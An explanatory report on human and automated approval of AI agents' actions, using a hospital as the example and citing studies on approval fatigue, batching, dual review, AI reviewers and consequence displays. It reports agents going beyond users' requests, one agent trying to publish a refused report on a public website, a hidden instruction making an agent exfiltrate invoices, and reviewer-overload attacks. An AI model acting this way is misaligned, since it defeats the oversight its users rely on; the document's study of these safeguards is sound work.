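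*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

High stakes don't seem to make people more careful when they approve agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action.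 These are self-reports, though people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, and the sample wasn't representative.

Reducing the number of approval requests is easier than getting people to read them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can change files freely but cannot reach other folders or unapproved websites. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%, because the agent had to ask only before acting outside it. A hospital could likewise let an agent draft an insurance request in a private workspace. Submitting the insurance request would still require approval, so the workspace would mainly remove approvals for less important steps.

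### Medication alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with a similar problem in electronic drug ordering, where the system may warn a doctor of an allergy, a duplicate prescription or a dangerous interaction, and the doctor can override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found a rate of about 53% and classified roughly half of the overrides it examined as appropriate. An override might be appropriate if, for instance, the doctor knows that the patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years.

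When doctors override a medication alert, they are sticking to their own decision to prescribe the drug, which they may have made for a good reason. Approving an agent's request is different because they are judging a decision made by somebody else's software. That might make them more sceptical, or it might make them less attentive because they never thought the case through.

The coding figures don't transfer directly either. Developers often approve commands whose effects are hard to see, while a pharmacist checking a morphine dose understands it well. Anthropic considers approval of each action workable only where users have the expertise to judge it, and it relied on fixed boundaries instead for its office agent, whose users mostly can't read computer commands. But a nurse on a ward is interrupted more often than a developer at a desk, and the person harmed by a nurse's mistake is usually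 the patient. The 13.6% and 53% figures don't belong in a hospital's risk assessment, but both settings give reason to expect that people who see many harmless requests will miss some harmful ones.

### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose a hospital runs 50 agents that each take 40 actions a day, and 10% of those actions need approval:

50 × 40 × 0.10 = 200 requests

Reviewing 200 requests at two minutes each takes about 6.7 hours. That is most of one person's working day, and it leaves little time for breaks or for requests that raise difficult questions.

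The hospital can reduce the load by grouping similar requests or by raising the threshold for asking. The last row uses Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of those actions, so the share of irreversible actions in a hospital is probably higher.

| Arrangement | Decisions a day | Time | Added risk |
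|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 10% of actions one at a time | 200 | 6.7 hours | Attention drops as the day goes on |
| Approve the same actions in groups of ten, at five minutes a group | 20 | 1.7 hours | One careless decision releases ten actions |
| Approve 5% of actions one at a time | 100 | 3.3 hours | 100 more actions go ahead without a person |
| Approve only irreversible actions, at 0.8% | 16 | 32 minutes | 184 more actions go ahead without a person |

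Grouping approval requests works best when the requests are alike and the differences stand out. Ten requests to send the same standard form could appear in a table, with the one going to an unusual recipient at the top. Ten unrelated drug orders would still need ten separate judgments, and a reviewer with five minutes would have only 30 seconds for each.

Raising the threshold removes checks, but it may leave the approver more alert for the rest. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer catches every harmful request among the first 25, then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a harmful request at position *n* in the queue is

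r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 25))

After the 65th request, the reviewer catches only one harmful request in five. If harmful requests are spread evenly through the day, this formula gives an average catch rate of about 38% for 200 requests, 56% for 100 and 100% for 16. Suppose ten of the original 200 requests are harmful. A reviewer shown all 200 would catch about four. A reviewer shown 100 would catch more only if at least seven of the ten were among them, so the higher threshold helps only if it picks out dangerous requests reasonably well.

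Turan chose the formula without fitting it to real people, and its assumption that a fresh reviewer never errs is generous. Anthropic's testers suggest that fresh reviewers do err. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also casts doubt on the idea that fewer requests automatically lead to better decisions. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 blocked 59.6% of those seven. When an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, people blocked 53.9% of the seven, so the shorter list did not make them stricter.

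An attacker can also overload a reviewer. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but never when it sent 26%. With enough harmless actions, the attack worked in both cases. A hospital should therefore limit how many requests one agent can make in an hour, or bar agents from starting the most serious approvals, as the cloud provider's network does.

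### When two people have to agree

Banks and pharmacies often require two people to agree before something important happens. If each reviewer misses 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same error only 1% of the time:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

If they always miss the same errors, adding the second reviewer gains nothing and 10% still get through. Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between. If *p* is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ measures how closely their mistakes go together, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then

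P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With ρ at 0.5, both reviewers miss 5.5% of errors, more than five times as many as if they were independent.

Two pharmacists who trained at the same hospital and look at the same incomplete screen will tend to overlook the same things. Each may also assume that the other has checked or will check. A hospital can reduce these problems by hiding the first reviewer's decision until the second has decided, and by asking each reviewer a different question. For example, a pharmacist could check the dose while a nurse confirms the patient's identity and latest blood results.

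Having two people review each of the 200 requests would take a combined 13.3 hours a day. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good requests and either can block a request, together they will wrongly refuse up to 10%. Double approval is therefore best reserved for a small number of serious actions.

### Why AI reviewers are a weaker check

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda informed by interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, advises against depending on an AI model as the second reviewer, even though a model never tires and can answer in seconds. Approval by several people works because they know different things and make relatively unrelated mistakes. AI models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and the same malicious text may fool them all. For the most important safeguards, Gekker and colleagues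 prefer human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain things.

They offer this as an argument without measuring how often AI reviewers fail together. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate for a different pair, a person and an AI model. The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. Some commands were evidently hard for both the people and the AI model to catch. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

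That small gain comes mostly from how poorly the testers did. Human review can serve as the independent safeguard only if the person is actually reviewing. A tired person who approves everything adds no protection, even though their mistakes are quite different from an AI model's.

### Where AI review makes sense

The case for AI review is strongest for actions that no person would otherwise check. In the example hospital, people review 200 actions a day, and another 1,800 go ahead without human review. An AI reviewer could examine all 1,800, and its errors would matter less because the hospital had already judged those actions lower-risk.

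Anthropic's automatic check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has opened, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden in a web page can get an action approved. An early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

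The newer version of the automatic check did better than people in live use, although this comparison is less reliable than the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

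An AI reviewer can also check serious requests before a person does. For example, it might hold Dr Osei's insurance request because the attachment mentions a second patient. It should be able to refuse or delay such requests but not give final approval, which official guidance reserves for a person. But as the AI reviewer improves, fewer harmful requests reach the doctor, which makes it easier for her to stop checking.

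An agent may try to reach the same result another way, whoever refuses its request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that this behavior is useful if the refusal concerned one tool but a problem if the person objected to the whole idea. Inside Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website instead. Anthropic's check blocked the attempt. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the check falls back to asking the user. A hospital's refusal form should let the doctor choose between "not like this" and "not at all", and the policy decision point should apply "not at all" to every tool the agent has.

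### Showing the consequences

Researchers have tested only some of the proposed remedies. The best-tested is telling the approver what an action will lead to. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue on theoretical grounds that permissions should describe effects, such as who receives which data, because tools change while the effects people care about stay the same.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested human approval with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted and the file has an ordinary name, so the approver can recognise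 the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step.

Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
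| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

According to the statement in the invoice case, the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The volunteer had to decide whether that broke the rules.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The additional benefit of the consequence statement is uncertain, because after adjustment the results are compatible with anything from a 20-point reduction in unsafe approvals to a 4-point increase. The statement didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of steps: volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either the log or the statement.

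The volunteers also had an easier job than a real approver in two ways. Half of their requests were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study, which gave them frequent reminders to look for trouble, whereas a pharmacist might see one bad request in several hundred. The statements were also always correct, while the software that Hossain and colleagues built to find such violations detected 89.2% of them. An approver who came to trust the statements could miss more of the undetected violations than someone who had to read the log.

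### Fewer and better-timed questions

Asking only about irreversible actions would cut the example hospital's load to about half an hour, but none of these experiments tested that rule on its own. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests a milder version in which each request states whether the user can undo the action. This would help only if the label were right. Someone can undo a change to a medicines list, but a nurse may give the wrong drug before they do. A hospital should therefore label an action reversible only if staff can undo its consequences before anyone is harmed.

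People can also set rules in advance so that the agent asks less often. Yan tested this with a third group, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but total time, including setting the rules, wasn't reliably lower. This group also blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. Some may have liked the extra actions, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. A records manager writing rules for a hospital would have more time and expertise than someone setting up an assistant in a few minutes.

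Hospitals should also measure how often approval requests interrupt staff, including how many requests each person receives in an hour, how long they spend on each one, and how their refusal rate changes during a shift. If someone approves four-page documents in three seconds, the hospital has a problem regardless of its policy. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing what their agents did, so many organisations probably couldn't produce these figures today. None of the studies tested whether collecting these figures makes approval safer.

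### Testing the approvers

A hospital can estimate how often an approver misses errors by occasionally adding a request with a known fault, such as the wrong patient's notes or ten times the normal dose, and recording whether the approver refuses it. Airports already test their staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Counting approvals can't show how many errors an approver missed, because nobody knows which of the real requests were bad.

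Anthropic's experiment used the same method, which worked well as a measurement. The experiment didn't test whether regular planted cases make people more careful, though they would at least make harmful-looking requests less rare.

A fair test needs a reasonable number of cases. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors has about a 12% chance of catching all of 20 planted ones:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The hospital would therefore learn more from a team's combined results over several months than from one person's score in a week. It must also ensure that a test request can never take effect. In Anthropic's study, approving the dangerous command ran nothing harmful because the researchers had changed only the text on the screen. A hospital could mark the test request in the dispensing system with a flag the pharmacist can't see, so that the system rejects the request even if the pharmacist approves it.

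Staff should know in advance that they will be tested with planted errors, and the hospital should pause the tests during emergencies. If a pharmacist approves several planted errors, the hospital should examine the queue first, because a replacement who receives the same 200 requests a day, with the same uninformative descriptions, will probably do no better.
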